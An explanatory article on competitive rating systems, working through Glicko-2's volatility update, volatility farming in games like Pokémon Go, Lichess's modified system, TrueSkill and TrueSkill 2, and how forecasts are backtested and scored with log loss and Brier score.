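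Glicko-2 gives each player a volatility σ, which sets how much the player's strength tends to shift from one rating period to the next. The usual starting value is 0.06, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 rating points per period (0.06 × 173.7). Erratic results raise σ, a higher σ widens the RD, and a wider RD makes the rating move further. If σ never changed, Glicko-2 would be Glicko with c equal to 173.7σ.

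Volatility doesn't appear in the forecast formula. It affects forecasts only through the RDs.

### One rating period, step by step

In Glickman's published example, a player rated 1500, with an RD of 200 and a volatility of 0.06, plays three games in a period, beating an opponent rated 1400 and losing to opponents rated 1550 and 1700. The inputs are in *The Glicko-2 Rating System*, a manual page for PlayerRatings, a package for the statistical language R.

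**Change of scale.** Glicko-2 subtracts 1500 from each rating, then divides the result and the RD by 173.7, the same constant s as before. This removes q from the formulas. The player's rating becomes μ = 0 and the RD becomes φ = 1.151. Each game then has the following values.

| Opponent | Opponent's RD | Result | g | Expected score E | g × (S − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +0.359 |
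| 1550 | 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −0.412 |
| 1700 | 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −0.219 |

The player expected 1.37 points and scored 1. The last column adds up to −0.272.

**Estimated variance.** The quantity v measures how loosely these games alone pin down the player's strength:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sum_j g_j^2E_j(1-E_j)} = 1.779$$

Its square root is 1.334, or 232 rating points, so three games tell very little.

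**Estimated improvement.** Multiplying v by the total of the last column gives

$$\Delta = v\sum_j g_j(S_j-E_j) = -0.484$$

which is −84 points. If the old rating counted for nothing, the three games would suggest a strength of about 1416.

**New volatility.** Glicko-2 then tests whether Δ, the gap between the results and the old rating, is surprisingly large. Some gap is expected because there are few games (v), the old rating was uncertain (φ²), and strength normally drifts a little (σ²). The square root of the sum of these three variances is 1.763, or 306 points. Δ is well below that at 84 points, so the volatility falls, but only from 0.06 to 0.059996.

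To find the new value, the algorithm solves f(x) = 0, where x is the logarithm of the squared volatility and σ is the old volatility:

$$f(x) = \frac{e^x(\Delta^2 - \varphi^2 - v - e^x)}{2(\varphi^2 + v + e^x)^2} - \frac{x - 2\ln\sigma}{\tau^2}$$

The first term is positive when Δ is larger than the variances can explain, and it pushes the volatility up. The second pulls the volatility back toward its old value, with a strength that depends on the constant τ (tau). The new volatility is the value at which the two terms balance. No formula gives it directly, so a program has to find it numerically. Glickman's original search procedure was unstable, and his site, *Glicko Ratings*, announced a corrected one in February 2012.

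**Widened RD.** The new volatility σ′ adds to the old uncertainty:

$$\varphi^* = \sqrt{\varphi^2 + \sigma'^2} = 1.153$$

The RD grows from 200 to 200.3. The calculation would end here for a player who had no games in the period, leaving the rating unchanged and the RD slightly larger.

**New RD and rating.** The last step has the same form as Glicko's update:

$$\varphi' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\varphi^{*2} + 1/v}} = 0.872 \qquad\qquad \mu' = \mu + \varphi'^2\sum_j g_j(S_j - E_j) = -0.207$$

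On the original scale, the player's new rating is 1464 and the new RD is 151.5. The rating moved 43% of the way from 1500 to 1416, the estimate from the games alone, because the update gives the new evidence a weight of φ′²/v. Elo with K = 20 would have lowered the rating by only 6 points. The larger drop of 36 points is reasonable because the player's strength was so uncertain at the start.

The PlayerRatings package implements both Glicko and Glicko-2, with slightly different timing. According to its *The Glicko Rating System*, the Glicko version widens RDs at the beginning of a period, while the Glicko-2 version may already have widened an active player's RD at the end of the previous one. Anyone comparing the two systems' forecasts for the same day has to check whether the reported RDs have already been widened.

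### Choosing τ and the rating period

The constant τ limits how far volatility can move in one period. Glickman recommends values between 0.3 and 1.2, and advises testing which value predicts results most accurately, as quoted in the documentation of npm's *Glicko 2 javascript implementation*. The default is 0.3 in RSTT and 1.2 in the R package PlayerRatings. The defaults in PlayerRatings were chosen to fit chess results, so there is at least some evidence for 1.2. Setting τ to zero or below in PlayerRatings freezes all volatilities.

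Volatility changes slowly whether τ is low or high. If a player with an RD of 50 and a volatility of 0.06 wins all 15 games in a month against equally rated opponents whose ratings are exact, the volatility rises to 0.0604 with τ = 0.5 and to 0.0625 with τ = 1.2. Most of the player's rating gain that month comes from the ordinary update, not from the rise in volatility.

Glicko-2 works best when rating periods are long enough for players to average at least 10 to 15 games in each, according to Glickman's guidance as quoted in Exglicko2, a package for the Elixir language. The algorithm treats all games in a period as simultaneous, so a long period leaves ratings out of date until it ends, as in FIDE's monthly lists. A short period has too few games to separate a real change in strength from luck. With 15 even games, the volatility of the player above rises if the score is 10 or more, or 5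 or less. With three games, even a 3–0 score raises it only a little.

### Losing on purpose

The volatility formula uses the square of Δ, so losing every game in a period raises volatility exactly as much as winning every game. Pokémon Go players found a way to exploit this.

Pokémon Go's battle league updates ratings after each short set of games. "Farming Volatility", a Reddit analysis that Norbe.7630 (2021) reposted on the forum of the online game Guild Wars 2, described how a strong player could exploit the system to reach an inflated rating. The player first loses on purpose until their rating is far below their real strength. They can then decide the result of every set against weak opponents, and they alternate between winning all the games in a set and losing all of them. The rating stays roughly the same while volatility rises, and RD rises with it. When the player starts trying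 to win, the rating returns to its proper level long before volatility subsides, so each further win adds far more points than usual. A lucky streak then takes the player to a peak that an honest player of the same strength would almost never reach. The game's developer, Niantic, hadn't published its formula, so the claim that it was Glicko-2 was an inference from how ratings behaved.

The formulas above show how large the effect can be. If a player keeps playing five even games per period against opponents with exact ratings, the RD settles where the widening from volatility equals the shrinking from new games:

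| Volatility | RD settles at | Points for beating an equal opponent | Noise in the rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 40 | 4.5 | 28 |
| 0.12 | 55 | 8.7 | 39 |
| 0.24 | 75 | 16.3 | 53 |

The noise column applies the formula for Elo's noise to the equivalent K. Doubling volatility nearly doubles the points gained or lost in each game. The average rating doesn't rise, because losses grow as well, but ratings reach higher peaks, which helps players on a leaderboard. After a streak that lifts it two standard deviations, a rating is 56 points above true strength at a volatility of 0.06 and 106 points above at 0.24.

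Volatility farming takes much longer when τ is low. With τ = 1.2, doubling volatility from 0.06 takes about 70 sets of five games, each set won or lost 5–0. With τ = 0.5, it takes about 400 sets, or 2,000 games. A low τ therefore protects against farming, but it also slows the response to real improvement that volatility was added to provide.

Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, treat the problem as a failure of incentives, since a player who wants the highest possible rating should never have a reason to lose. They found the same weakness in the rating system used by the programming-contest site TopCoder, which also has a volatility parameter. In a post under the name EbTech, Ebtekar measured the effect by applying TopCoder's system to past contests from another site, Codeforces. He simulated what would happen if tourist, one of the world's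 best competitive programmers, sometimes lost deliberately. The simulated tourist repeated his real results for 45 rounds, came last in any of the next 45 when his rating was above 2975, and returned to his real results for the final 15. His rating ended at 3807, compared with 3284 for honest play.

That is a gain of 523 points from 45 rounds of sabotage. The simulation used TopCoder's formula, though, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much a player could gain this way under Glicko-2. One commenter under the post objected that nobody had yet done this on TopCoder, but players had done it in Pokémon Go.

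### Caps, floors and Lichess's version

The simplest fix is to limit RD and volatility. In the thread under Norbe.7630's post, another player replied that Guild Wars 2 sets minimum and maximum values for both, so that farming can't go on indefinitely. The same player added that few people can win or lose the game's team matches at will. One online Go server caps volatility at 0.15. Ordinary players there stay around 0.06 or lower, while some erratic computer players reach the cap.

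Many games also set a floor on RD, such as the 30 points in Skyweaver's *ranking public white paper*. A floor keeps the ratings of very active players from becoming almost fixed. It does not stop RD from rising, but it reduces the advantage of deliberately inflating it. With a floor of 45, every player gains at least 5.8 points for beating an equal opponent. The player with doubled volatility in the table above gains 8.7, which is 1.5 times as much, compared with 1.9 times without the floor.

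Lichess, a free chess site, is the best-documented case of a service that changed the Glicko-2 algorithm. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, by a member of the Lichess team, argues that the site's version shouldn't be called Glicko-2 because it updates ratings after every game instead of using rating periods. *UniMaia* (2026), which trained a chess program on the site's games, reports that new accounts start at 1500 and that ratings can't fall below 400, a floor that was 600 until March 2023. Lichess also rates its chess puzzles with the same system, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) uses those ratings to measure difficulty.

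When a system processes games one at a time, only an upset raises volatility, and even then by very little. For a single game between equals, Δ² equals v whichever side wins, so it is a little smaller than v + φ² + σ² and the volatility falls. Someone who wins 20 games in a row against evenly matched opponents loses a little volatility after each one. If the same 20 games fall in one rating period, Δ is 347 points, while chance and uncertainty would explain about 90, so volatility rises. Lichess has in effect given up the feature that distinguishes Glicko-2 from Glicko, and this also removes most of the opportunity for volatility farming.

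Lichess widens the RDs of inactive players so that they have less influence on their opponents' ratings. It also sets a minimum RD, which it has lowered over time to steady the ratings of active players. A commenter under EbTech's post reported that most people with many games had an RD of 45 or 46. Lichess admits players to its leaderboards only if their RD is below a cutoff. It tightened that cutoff because cheaters and "peaksitters", who stop playing after a lucky streak, kept appearing there. A peaksitter's RD grows until it passes the cutoff, and the player drops off the leaderboard. The same rule would exclude anyone who had deliberately inflated their RD.

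The article still favours proper rating periods, because a volatile rating recovers quickly after someone has manipulated it, with less harm to opponents. Pokémon Go weakens that argument, since updating in batches was what made extreme results so rewarding there. Ebtekar and Liu instead built Elo-MMR, a new system for contests with many participants. They proved that a better performance in it never leads to a lower rating, and they modelled changes in skill so that players can keep momentum but not exploit it. Lichess has kept its simpler version because rating in batches would take more work to build and more computation to run, since the site would need both a stable rating and a live one. It leaves the remaining abuse to its moderators.

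## TrueSkill and TrueSkill 2: skill as a probability distribution, for individuals and teams

Elo and Glicko-2 rate games between two players. A match of the shooter *Halo* might have eight people all fighting one another, or two teams of eight, and it produces only a finishing order. Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, needed a skill estimate for each person, because the next match would put them on a different team. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) covers all these formats with one model of how skill leads to results.

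TrueSkill represents each player's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the best estimate, and σ measures how uncertain it is, like Glicko's rating deviation. (In Glicko-2, σ stands for volatility instead.) Newcomers start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, so their skill could be almost anywhere between 0 and 50.

In each game, a player's performance follows a normal distribution centered on their skill. Its standard deviation β, the performance noise, is 25/6 by default, or about 4.17. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. Teams finish in order of performance, except that two teams draw if their performances differ by no more than a draw margin ε.

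The noise β corresponds to the 200 points in Elo's normal curve, so one TrueSkill point is worth about 48 Elo points. A newcomer's σ is then 400 Elo points, not far from Glicko's starting value of 350.

### The forecast for two players

Leave draws aside for now. As in Thurstone's model, the higher performance wins and the variances of the two performances add. But each player's skill is now uncertain too, so A's performance has variance σ_A² + β² around μ_A, and B's has variance σ_B² + β² around μ_B. The forecast is therefore

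$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}\right) \qquad c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

With the default β, a gap of 5 points between the means gives these forecasts:

| σ of the two players | c | Favourite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both exactly known | 5.89 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 2 | 6.54 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 8.33 | 10.40 | 0.68 |
| 8.33 and 8.33 | 13.18 | 0.65 |

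Two ordinary newcomers each start at 25, so the forecast is 50%. The last row applies only if a game gives some newcomers a head start, perhaps because they have done well in another mode.

TrueSkill's forecast follows exactly from its assumptions, because a normal curve averaged over a normal distribution is still normal. Glicko uses a logistic curve, which doesn't stay logistic when averaged this way, so its forecast needs an approximation.

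If both skills are known exactly, a player with a lead of one β has a 76% chance of winning (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025, *TrueSkill Through Time*). *The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010), a widely used guide for programmers, gives about 80%, but that would take a lead of 1.19β. In *Modelling the outcome of games*, a chapter of an online textbook, Winn checks the formula by simulating 1,000 games between players with skills of 15 and 12.5, each with a noise of 5. The stronger player won 63.1% of the games, and the formula gives 63.8%.

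### Teams and the draw margin

Because a team's performance is a sum, the forecast for teams adds up the means and the variances. If the two teams have n players between them,

$$P(\text{team A wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_A \mu - \sum_B \mu}{\sqrt{n\beta^2 + \sum \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where the last sum runs over everyone in the game. Suppose that all the players have σ = 2. In a match of four against four, a total lead of 5 points gives a 65% chance of winning, compared with 78% one-on-one, because eight people's luck now affects the result. But if every member of one team is 5 points better than their counterpart, the lead is 20 points and the chance is 94%. With eight a side it is 98%. The same edge per player counts for more in bigger teams, since skill adds up faster than luck does.

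When teams differ in size, TrueSkill's forecast depends on where zero sits on the skill scale. If four players with μ = 25 face three others with μ = 25, the fourth player adds 25 points to the larger team, which is given a 98% chance of winning. Adding 25 points to everyone's mean raises that chance above 99.99%, although the same shift would change nothing in a game between equal numbers. A player of zero skill adds nothing to the team, and Microsoft Research notes that players who shoot their own teammates can end up with negative skill.

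TrueSkill assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. Winn points out in *Extensions to the core model* that this would be wrong for a team race in which only the fastest driver's time counts. The team's performance should then be the highest of its members' performances. The assumption also fails for people who play better with friends than with strangers. Microsoft Research says such a player gets a rating between the two levels, slightly too low for games with friends and too high for games with strangers.

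The draw margin ε comes from how often a game type produces draws. For two sides of equal, exactly known skill,

$$P(\text{draw}) = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}\,\beta}\right) - 1$$

so a one-on-one game with 10% draws needs ε = 0.74. A win now requires a lead of more than ε, and the numerator of the forecast becomes μ_A − μ_B − ε. In the example with a gap of 5 and both σs at 2, the favourite has a 74% chance of winning, a 7% chance of drawing and a 19% chance of losing. Unlike Elo and Glicko, then, TrueSkill forecasts all three results.

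Herbrich and colleagues set the draw margin ε from the share of draws in all games, including uneven ones. Uneven games produce fewer draws, so the model should predict slightly too few draws overall. The predicted chance of a draw also depends on the skill gap and not on how good the players are, although Microsoft Research acknowledges that strong chess players draw more often than beginners.

### How one result changes a rating

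Suppose two newcomers, A and B, play and A wins. Before the game, the distribution of A's performance minus B's was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 13.2. A's win rules out every negative value, and the average of the remaining values is +10.5.

TrueSkill divides the 10.5 points between skill and luck according to how much each contributed to the variance of the difference, which was 173.6. Uncertainty about A's skill contributed 69.4, or 40%, uncertainty about B's skill contributed another 40%, and luck contributed the remaining 20%. A's mean therefore rises by 4.2 to 29.2, B's falls by 4.2 to 20.8, and the rest counts as luck.

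In general, write t for the winner's lead before the game divided by c, and φ for the height of the standard bell curve. The updates are

$$\mu_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{winner}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{winner}}}{c}\,v(t) \qquad \mu_{\text{loser}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{loser}} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{loser}}}{c}\,v(t) \qquad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

The function v measures how surprising a result is. It is close to zero when a heavy favourite wins and grows as the result becomes less likely. If both players have a σ of 2, a favourite with a 5-point lead gains 0.23 points for a win and loses 0.82 for a defeat. The probabilities of these results are 78% and 22%, so the favourite's expected change is zero.

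Each player's μ changes in proportion to their variance, so uncertain ratings move further, as in Glicko. If a newcomer beats an established player with μ = 25 and σ = 2, the newcomer gains 5.3 points and the opponent loses 0.3.

The result also narrows both players' σ:

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right) \qquad w(t) = v(t)\,\big(v(t) + t\big)$$

Since w is always between 0 and 1, a result can only reduce the variance, by making some levels of skill less plausible. After one game, the two newcomers each have σ = 7.19. An upset reduces σ more than an expected win. In the game with a 5-point favourite, both players' σ falls from 2 to 1.96 if the favourite wins and to 1.93 if the underdog wins. Glicko's RD would shrink by the same amount either way, because its formula doesn't use the result.

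With a normal curve, v has no upper limit. A player with σ = 2 loses 0.49 points after a defeat by an equal and 2.04 points, about four times as many, after a defeat by someone 20 points weaker. In Elo, a player can lose at most K points, which is twice the loss after a defeat by an equal. One freak result, such as a defeat caused by a dropped connection, can therefore do more damage to a rating in TrueSkill than in Elo. Ebtekar and Liu suggest that modeling performance with a different distribution might limit the effect of outliers, but they knew of no work that had extended TrueSkill in this way. They also knew of no proof that a player can never benefit from losing on purpose.

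### What the approximation loses

After the first result, the distribution of a player's skill is no longer exactly normal. TrueSkill replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, so two numbers are still enough to describe each player's skill.

Once A has beaten B, their skills are linked, so if A turns out to be weaker than expected, B is probably weaker still. TrueSkill ignores this link because it stores each player's skill separately. For an immediate rematch between the two newcomers, it gives A a 76% chance of winning, whereas the exact calculation under the same model gives 79.5%.

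The order of games also affects TrueSkill's ratings. Landfried and Mocskos give an example with three players of fixed skill, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each player has one win and one loss, so the results don't favour anyone. But TrueSkill processes the games in sequence and doesn't use later games to revise its earlier estimates. After the third game it rates A at −2.7 and B at about 0.1, on a scale where β is 1 and newcomers start at 0 with σ = 6. It would then give B a 68% chance of beating A, although A won their only game.

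Their software implements TrueSkill Through Time, an extension published in 2007 that passes information both backward and forward through the whole record. This method puts all three players at exactly zero. It also makes strengths from different eras comparable, and the original work applied it to the history of chess. In a backtest, it must still use only results from before the game it is forecasting.

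### Many players, and credit within a team

In a free-for-all, TrueSkill compares each player with the next one in the finishing order, then passes the adjustments up and down the order until they stop changing. In Microsoft Research's example of a match among eight newcomers, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 36.8, nearly three times the gain from a single one-on-one win, and the last player's falls to 13.2. The fourth-place player's mean rises only to 26.3, but that player's σ falls furthest, to 4.87. The winner's σ is still 5.75 after the match, because the result sets no upper limit on how good the winner is.

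In a team match, every member's mean moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to that member's σ², so the players whose skill is least certain get the largest updates. In an even match of four against four, with every σ at 2, each winner gains 0.24 points, half as much as in an even one-on-one game. Two friends who always play together and have the same σ get identical updates, so their ratings can't show which of them is better, however many games they play. If either sometimes plays with other people, the ratings can reflect the difference between them. Microsoft Research compares this to weighing objects two at a time on a balance, where new pairings reveal the individual weights.

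Graepel and Herbrich (2006), in *Ranking and Matchmaking*, explain how slow team results are by counting bits of information. A game between two sides, with no draws, tells at most one bit, and a team has to share it. Microsoft Research gives the minimum number of games per player for finding a skill level:

| Format | Games per player |
|---|---|
| 8 players, all against all | 3 |
| 2 players | 12 |
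| 4 teams of 2 | 10 |
| 2 teams of 4 | 46 |
| 2 teams of 8 | 91 |

The numbers are based on sorting players into 50 levels, which takes 5.6 bits per player, and on the assumption that the better side always wins. In Microsoft's experiments, players needed two to three times as many games, so someone who plays only eight-a-side matches may need 200 or more before their rating is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

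### The dynamics term

If σ only shrank, ratings would eventually stop moving. *Allowing the skills to vary* reports that this happened when Microsoft gave an early version to test players. Some people's ratings stuck at low values while they improved, so they kept getting opponents who were too weak. Winn reproduced the fault with 100 simulated players, one of whom improved in steps. The fixed-skill model's estimate fell far behind that player's true skill, and σ was too small for the estimated range to include it.

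The remedy is to widen every player's uncertainty slightly before each game:

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2 + \gamma^2 \qquad \gamma = \frac{25}{300} \approx 0.083$$

For someone who plays only even one-on-one games against similar opponents, σ settles at 0.79, where the widening and the shrinking balance. Each win then raises the mean by exactly γ, or 4 Elo points, which is equivalent to K = 8. By the formula for Elo's time constant, a rating with that K needs 87 games to remove 63% of an error. Microsoft Research says it designed the system to take 50 to 100 games to track a substantial change in skill.

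Glicko increases a player's RD during time away, but TrueSkill increases σ once per game, no matter how much time passes between games. A player who returns after two years therefore has the same σ as on the day they left, and TrueSkill's forecasts for them are just as certain.

### Why leaderboards show μ − 3σ

Xbox leaderboards rank players by μ − 3σ, which a player's true skill almost certainly exceeds. Herbrich and colleagues call this the 1% point of the distribution, though only about 0.1% of a normal distribution lies below it. A newcomer's displayed skill is 25 − 3 × 8.33 ≈ 0. Players climb by winning and by playing enough games to shrink σ, so a few lucky wins aren't enough to reach the top.

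The displayed number is unsuitable for forecasting because greater uncertainty about a player's skill lowers it. In an example from Microsoft Research, a player with μ = 30 and σ = 5 is displayed at 15, while a friend with μ = 28 and σ = 2 is displayed at 22. The friend ranks higher, but the correct forecast gives the player, who has the higher mean, a 60% chance of winning. Putting the displayed numbers into the formula, with β as the only noise, would give the player a 12% chance.

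The displayed rating can fall even after a win. One player of the racing game Project Gotham Racing 3 complained of dropping about 50 places after beating three lower-ranked drivers. The win was so predictable that it added almost no information, so μ hardly rose, while the dynamics term had widened σ before the race.

Programmers can also mistake match quality for a win probability. TrueSkill picks opponents by match quality, a score between 0 and 1 that compares their chance of drawing with that of two equal players of known skill. The documentation of the Python package *TrueSkill* uses this score to warn of an unfair match. For two newcomers it is 0.447, although each has a 50% chance of winning. The score is low because their true skills might be far apart.

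### The Halo 2 beta test

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on thousands of games from the trial release of Halo 2, in four modes. They compared it with an Elo system that used the normal curve and a K-factor of 24, a common value in chess. Elo has no rule for teams or for more than two players, so they treated each match as a set of duels between every pair of opponents and gave each player the average of the resulting updates.

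The error is the share of pairs of teams that a system put in the wrong order before the game.

| Mode | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, on TrueSkill's closest games | TrueSkill, on Elo's closest games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 players, all against all | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| 4 against 4 | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
| 1 against 1 | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
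| 8 against 8 | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

Across all games, the two systems perform similarly. TrueSkill does 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points better in three modes and slightly worse in four-a-side games. The paper gives no margins of error.

The gaps in the last two columns are much larger, but those columns cover different games. Each system selected the 20% of games it rated as most evenly matched, and the other system predicted the results. The 40.57% and 30.83% for one-on-one games therefore show which system was better at recognising an even game, and don't compare the two systems on the same task. Elo did little better than guessing on the games TrueSkill selected, while TrueSkill did slightly better than its own average on the games Elo selected, which means that many of Elo's selections weren't close.

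Graepel and Herbrich's article suggests why. Across all players, Elo ratings were still bunched around the starting value, while TrueSkill's had spread out. Elo therefore predicted an even match between any two players whose ratings hadn't yet moved far from the start. Among players with at least 50 games, the two distributions began to look alike. Two of the best players in the all-against-all mode reached their level in about ten games under TrueSkill, but took far longer under Elo. Much of TrueSkill's advantage in this test came from learning faster about new players, and everyone in a beta test is new. An Elo system with a high K for beginners, such as FIDE's, would probably have narrowed the gap.

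Herbrich and colleagues don't explain why TrueSkill lost to Elo with four a side in the table of errors, but they do discuss a related failure. If a system judges matches well, the ones it rates as most even should produce the most draws. This held for TrueSkill in the one-on-one and all-against-all modes but not with four a side. They suggested this was because most of those games were Capture the Flag, in which players divide into attackers and defenders, so adding up individual performances may not describe the team. The same explanation could cover the prediction errors. However, TrueSkill used the same sum with eight a side and beat Elo there, so any fault would lie in how Capture the Flag works and not in team games generally.

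### TrueSkill 2

By design, the original TrueSkill uses only the finishing order of a match. Graepel and Herbrich argued that using any other statistic would change how people play. If captured flags raised a player's rating, everyone would rush for the flag, and some would shoot the teammate carrying it. Microsoft Research gave the same answer to a Halo 3 player who kept topping the scoreboard on losing teams and gained nothing: "whenever individual measurements enter the equation there will be trouble".

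*TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) added data that online shooters already record: each player's kills, experience, how often they quit, whether they joined as part of a squad, and their skill in other modes of the same game. These data supplement the win or loss, which carries at most one bit of information, so the system can estimate a new player's skill much sooner.

In *TrueSkill*, a post on the gaming site Giant Bomb, gamer_152 summarises the errors that researchers found in the original TrueSkill's forecasts. Squads of four won 5% more often than TrueSkill predicted. Win rates differed by up to 13% between players with many kills per minute and players with few, but TrueSkill predicted a difference of only 2%. It also slightly overrated newcomers and counted results for or against players who had quit in the first seconds of a match. Counting how often a system picks the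 winner can miss these errors in its probabilities.

On past matches of Halo 5, *TrueSkill 2* picked the winner 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. The improvement is large, but the 52% understates how well the original predicts, because Halo 5 used TrueSkill ratings to form teams of nearly equal strength. TrueSkill should do little better than chance on matches it arranged that way. In the Halo 2 trial, it picked the winner in about 65% of four-a-side games. TrueSkill 2's 68% shows that the Halo 5 matches were often uneven in ways that its extra evidence could detect. Once TrueSkill 2 arranges the matches, its own accuracy should also fall toward 50%.

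The fairness of the matches is a better check. According to gamer_152, Josh Menke, who tuned matchmaking at Halo's developer, 343 Industries, reported that matches became fairer after the change in April 2018. The weakest 10% of players went from winning 37% of their games to 50%.

Despite these results, the old objection about incentives still applies. Under TrueSkill 2, a player who fights well can gain rating even after losing a match, which gives players some reason to chase kills at the team's expense. Microsoft accepted that risk in exchange for accuracy. It has since used the system in Gears 5, Halo Infinite and Forza Motorsport, and Halo Infinite's developers tell players on Halo Waypoint that their kills and deaths count.

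## How predicted probabilities are scored against results

Nobody can observe a player's true strength, so testers judge a rating system by its forecasts. They run it over past games, record the probability it gave to each result, and average the errors. Szczecinski stresses that an objective test needs a probability model, because a ranking alone gives no probabilities to check.

### Running a backtest

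A backtest replays past games in order and forecasts each one only from the games before it. The procedure is the same for Elo, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill:

1. Sort the games by date and give every player a starting rating.
2. Forecast the next game from the current ratings. If the system uses rating periods, forecast every game in the next period.
3. Record each forecast next to the result.
4. Update the ratings with those results and go back to step 2.

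The earliest forecasts are a poor test of a rating system because nearly everyone still has the starting rating, so testers leave a warm-up period out of the average error. In *A Comparison of Rating Systems for Competitive Women's Beach Volleyball*, Glickman, Hennessy and Bent grouped 10,814 matches from 2007 to 2014 into 32 three-month periods. They ran four rating systems on all 32 periods but scored only the last eight. They used a search program to repeat this with different settings and find those with the lowest average error. For Elo, the best K was 19.8.

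A system scores slightly too well on the games used to tune it, and a system with more settings gains more from tuning. Elo had one setting here and the most flexible system had four. K, τ or β should therefore be tuned on earlier games and the final score calculated on later ones. Glickman and colleagues kept 1,427 matches from 2015 for the final score, but they froze the ratings at the end of 2014, so that score covers forecasts made up to a year ahead.

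*Comparing Predictive Performance Of Chess Ratings With The PlayerRatings Package* (Stephenson, 2012) gives an idea of how much better a rating system can score on the games used to tune it than on new games. Stephenson ran several systems on chess games from 1999 to 2005, tuned them on games from 2006, and then scored them on held-out games from 2007. On the 2006 games, Glicko's advantage over Elo was 2.31% of Elo's advantage over a coin flip, compared with 1.11% on the 2007 games. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, because he tuned both systems and the two years may have differed in other ways.

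Stephenson saw a similar drop in accuracy in Australian football. *Rating Australian Rules Football Teams With The PlayerRatings Package* (Stephenson, 2020) reports wrong picks in 24.0% of the 196 games from 2011 that he used for tuning and in 27.8% of the 108 games from 2012 that he didn't. With so few games, a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Leaks

A leak is any information in a forecast that nobody had before the game. The crudest kind comes from using final ratings to predict the games that produced them. Suppose two players rated 1500 meet once, with K = 20, and A wins. The forecast before the game was 0.50, which gives a log penalty of 0.693. A's final rating is 1510 and B's is 1490. These ratings give A a 0.529 chance of winning the game just played, and the penalty falls to 0.637. With K = 40 it falls to 0.585. The penalty falls even if A won by pure luck, and it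 falls further with a higher K, so choosing K to minimize it would give a value far too high.

Splitting the games at random into a training half and a test half causes a subtler leak. In a knockout tournament, a player in the final must have won the semi-final, so the pairing in a training game can reveal the result of a test game. Online sites that pair people by rating create the same problem. Because of this concern, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* first used a random split to test whether the Bradley-Terry model fits real games, then added a second test based only on ratings from earlier games.

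In comparing forecasts, that study averages the loss from the first game onward and chooses each system's settings to minimize the loss on those same games. Its figures show how well a system can do while it learns about a new pool of players, and they are a little too good as a guide to future games.

Missing forecasts can also distort a comparison. By default, PlayerRatings gives no forecast for a game involving a player with fewer than 15 games, and R Documentation's *Prediction Evaluation* says that the software's scoring function drops missing forecasts. If another system forecasts every game, its average includes many of the games that are hardest to predict, while the PlayerRatings average leaves them out. A fair comparison uses only games that both systems forecast.

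Public prediction contests have to be designed so that entrants can't see the results they are forecasting. Sonas (2010), in *Running Kaggle Chess Ratings Contest*, describes a dilemma he faced when he set one up on Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions. Entrants needed the results of one tournament to forecast the next, but anyone who had those results could cheat when forecasting the first. For a later contest, Glickman had to forecast months 133 to 135 of a chess record without seeing any of their results. He therefore tuned his system by forecasting months 130 to 132 from ratings that stopped at month 129. Updating the ratings after every month would have tuned the system for the easier task of forecasting one month ahead.

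### Correct picks, log loss and Brier score

The simplest score is the share of games won by the side given more than a 50% chance. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better for log loss and the Brier score.

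A forecast of 0.76 has a log loss of 0.274 if the favourite wins and 1.427 if the favourite loses. Its Brier score is 0.24² = 0.058 after a win and 0.76² = 0.578 after a loss. A forecast of 0.50 has a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25 whichever player wins.

Now suppose that the favourite really does win 76 games out of 100, and five forecasters each give the same probability for every game:

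| Forecast for the favourite | Correct picks | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no pick | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.55 | 76% | 0.646 | 0.227 |
| 0.76 | 76% | 0.551 | 0.182 |
| 0.95 | 76% | 0.758 | 0.219 |
| 1.00 | 76% | infinite | 0.240 |

The share of correct picks is the same for anyone who names the favourite, whether the probability was 0.55 or 1.00. Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest for the forecaster who gave the true probability. The algebra shows that this is no accident. Write q for the true probability and p for the forecast. The expected Brier score is

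$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. For log loss, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again means p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.76 therefore expects the best score from reporting 0.76.

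A score can look sensible without being proper. In *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis*, a thread on the forum of an online Go server, one player objected that the share of correct picks treats a huge upset like a tiny one. The player first suggested averaging 1 − p after a win and p after a loss, which is the mean absolute error. For q = 0.76, its expected value is 0.365 for an honest forecast and only 0.24 for a forecast of 1.00, and rounding the favorite's probability up to 1 always gives the best expected score.

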